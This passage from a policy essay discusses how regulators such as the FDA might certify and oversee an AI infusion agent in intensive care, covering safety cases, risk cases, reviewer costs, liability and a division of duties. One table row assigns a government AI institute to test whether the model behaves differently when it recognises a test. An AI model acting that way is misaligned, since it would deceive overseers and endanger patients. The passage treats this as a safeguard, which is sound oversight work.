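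Lee and colleagues give further reasons why traditional safety cases fit AI badly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They often have no correct answer to compare its output with, so they argue that it is no worse than existing practice, which nobody certified either. And a company that builds on another company's model, as the infusion agent's maker does, may not control when the model changes.

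The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more basic criticism: safety cases make people reason badly, and he thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues, who cite him, reply that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence about risk throughout development. They say he is describing what engineers call "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes. Their reply is fair as a description of good practice, but the Nimrod aircraft's safety case came from an industry with long experience of writing them, so good intentions evidently don't prevent paper safety.

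As a safeguard, a separate team could write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected the idea, and because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Neither point shows that a risk case would be useless alongside a safety case. A regulator could test this cheaply by giving a second team the infusion agent's safety case and two weeks to find a way a patient could die that the maker had left out.

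Lee and colleagues assign checking to a government assurance body or an accredited third party, which would examine whether a case is complete, consistent and based on authentic evidence. A shared registry would keep the approved versions so that overseers could trace changes. The checker would also need to check the assumptions, because a complete and consistent argument can still rest on a false one, such as that the pressure sensor is always level with the heart.

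### Whether any agency has the staff or the speed

Trump gave one version of the main practical objection to this when he announced the accord. He told reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Duball also reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete because the technology had moved on. Both men preferred that the companies police themselves, with outside auditors as a check.

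The concern about staff and speed is justified. NASA took up to six months to review some hazard reports for just two capsules, and AI developers release new models far more often than Boeing designs new capsules. A regulator that checked every model for every purpose would fall behind.

Certifying only human-critical uses makes the job much smaller. Suppose a regulator receives 40 applications a year and each takes eight reviewers six months. It would need 160 reviewers. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $48 million a year, or $1.2 million per application. The FDA already charges large companies more than half a million dollars for a premarket approval application, so fees could plausibly cover much of the cost. Hiring reviewers would be harder than funding them, because AI companies pay much more than governments do. The regulator could borrow specialists from a government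 AI institute for the few questions that require deep knowledge of language models.

Private assessors could do some of the remaining work. Under an existing programme, accredited private organisations review applications for certain lower-risk medical devices, and the FDA aims to make the final decision within 30 days of receiving their recommendation. The programme excludes the riskiest devices, so extending it to the infusion agent would be a substantial change. If a regulator extended it, the regulator should choose the assessor for each application and pay it from the maker's fee, because an assessor that depends on the maker for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

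Change control plans would spare the regulator from reviewing many routine updates. For a new version of a general-purpose model, the regulator could at least automate the repeat tests and have its reviewers examine only unexpected results. It could also use AI to look for gaps in a long safety case, though a reviewing model might miss the same things as the model under review.

Other critics of self-policing rely more on the courts. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told reporters that reducing AI's risks requires "robust legal liability" as well as regulation. Liability doesn't need a large agency, and it gives companies a reason to prevent harms that no regulator thought of. But a family can sue only if somebody realises that the AI caused the death. In the trial described earlier, the infusion agent would cause about 3 of 665 deaths,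 and most of the families would probably never find out. Liability works better for a driverless car that hits a pedestrian than for an agent whose errors have effects that look like those of the disease.

### Who would do what for the infusion agent

No single candidate has everything that NASA has, but a sector regulator comes closest because it can refuse. It would need others to supply the knowledge of AI models and the control over hospital wards that it lacks. For a hospital in the United States, the steps could be divided like this:

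| Step | Who does it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Set the highest acceptable risk to a patient | FDA, before it sees any results | No separate refusal; the FDA consults the public first |
| Write the reference mission, hazard reports and safety case | Device maker | FDA |
| Supply evidence about the language model and give notice of changes | Model developer, through a confidential master file | FDA |
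| Test whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test | Government AI institute | FDA, on the institute's advice |
| Run the abort and sensor tests | Device maker, with an accredited laboratory that the FDA chooses | FDA |
| Grant the certificate | FDA | FDA |
| Check the ward's staffing, pumps and drug strength | Hospital safety officer from outside the intensive care unit | The safety officer, or the state health department |
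| Accept the remaining risk on the patients' behalf | Senior intensive care doctor with no part in buying the agent | That doctor |
| Classify and investigate serious events | Investigators independent of the hospital, the maker and the FDA | FDA, which can suspend the certificate |

In Europe, a notified body would examine the evidence and grant the certificate, and national authorities could order the agent off the market. The investigators should be independent of the FDA because its approval might have been the mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American aviation accidents separately from the FAA for the same reason.

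An auditor hired under the White House Accord would have a smaller job. It could check that the model developer keeps the bedside version fixed and tells the device maker about any faults it finds. The device maker's contract should give the FDA the right to see the auditor's full report, including anything the developer wanted to leave out.

State health departments matter because some already regulate staffing, which the FDA doesn't. California requires at least one nurse for every two intensive care patients, so a unit there could not lawfully use a reference mission with four beds per nurse. The maker would have to persuade the state to change its rule, so a regulator with the power to refuse would at least consider the staffing level.

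The FDA's power to suspend the certificate could weaken as the agent spreads. If hospitals used it in 10,000 beds and moved from two beds per nurse to four, they would have 2,500 nurses on a shift instead of 5,000. If the FDA then suspended the agent overnight, they would be 2,500 nurses short by morning, and patients might die as a result. The FDA would be under pressure to leave a faulty agent running, much as NASA was under pressure to keep its second capsule. The FDA should therefore require each hospital, before cutting its staff, to show how it would care for its patients if the agent were suspended overnight.
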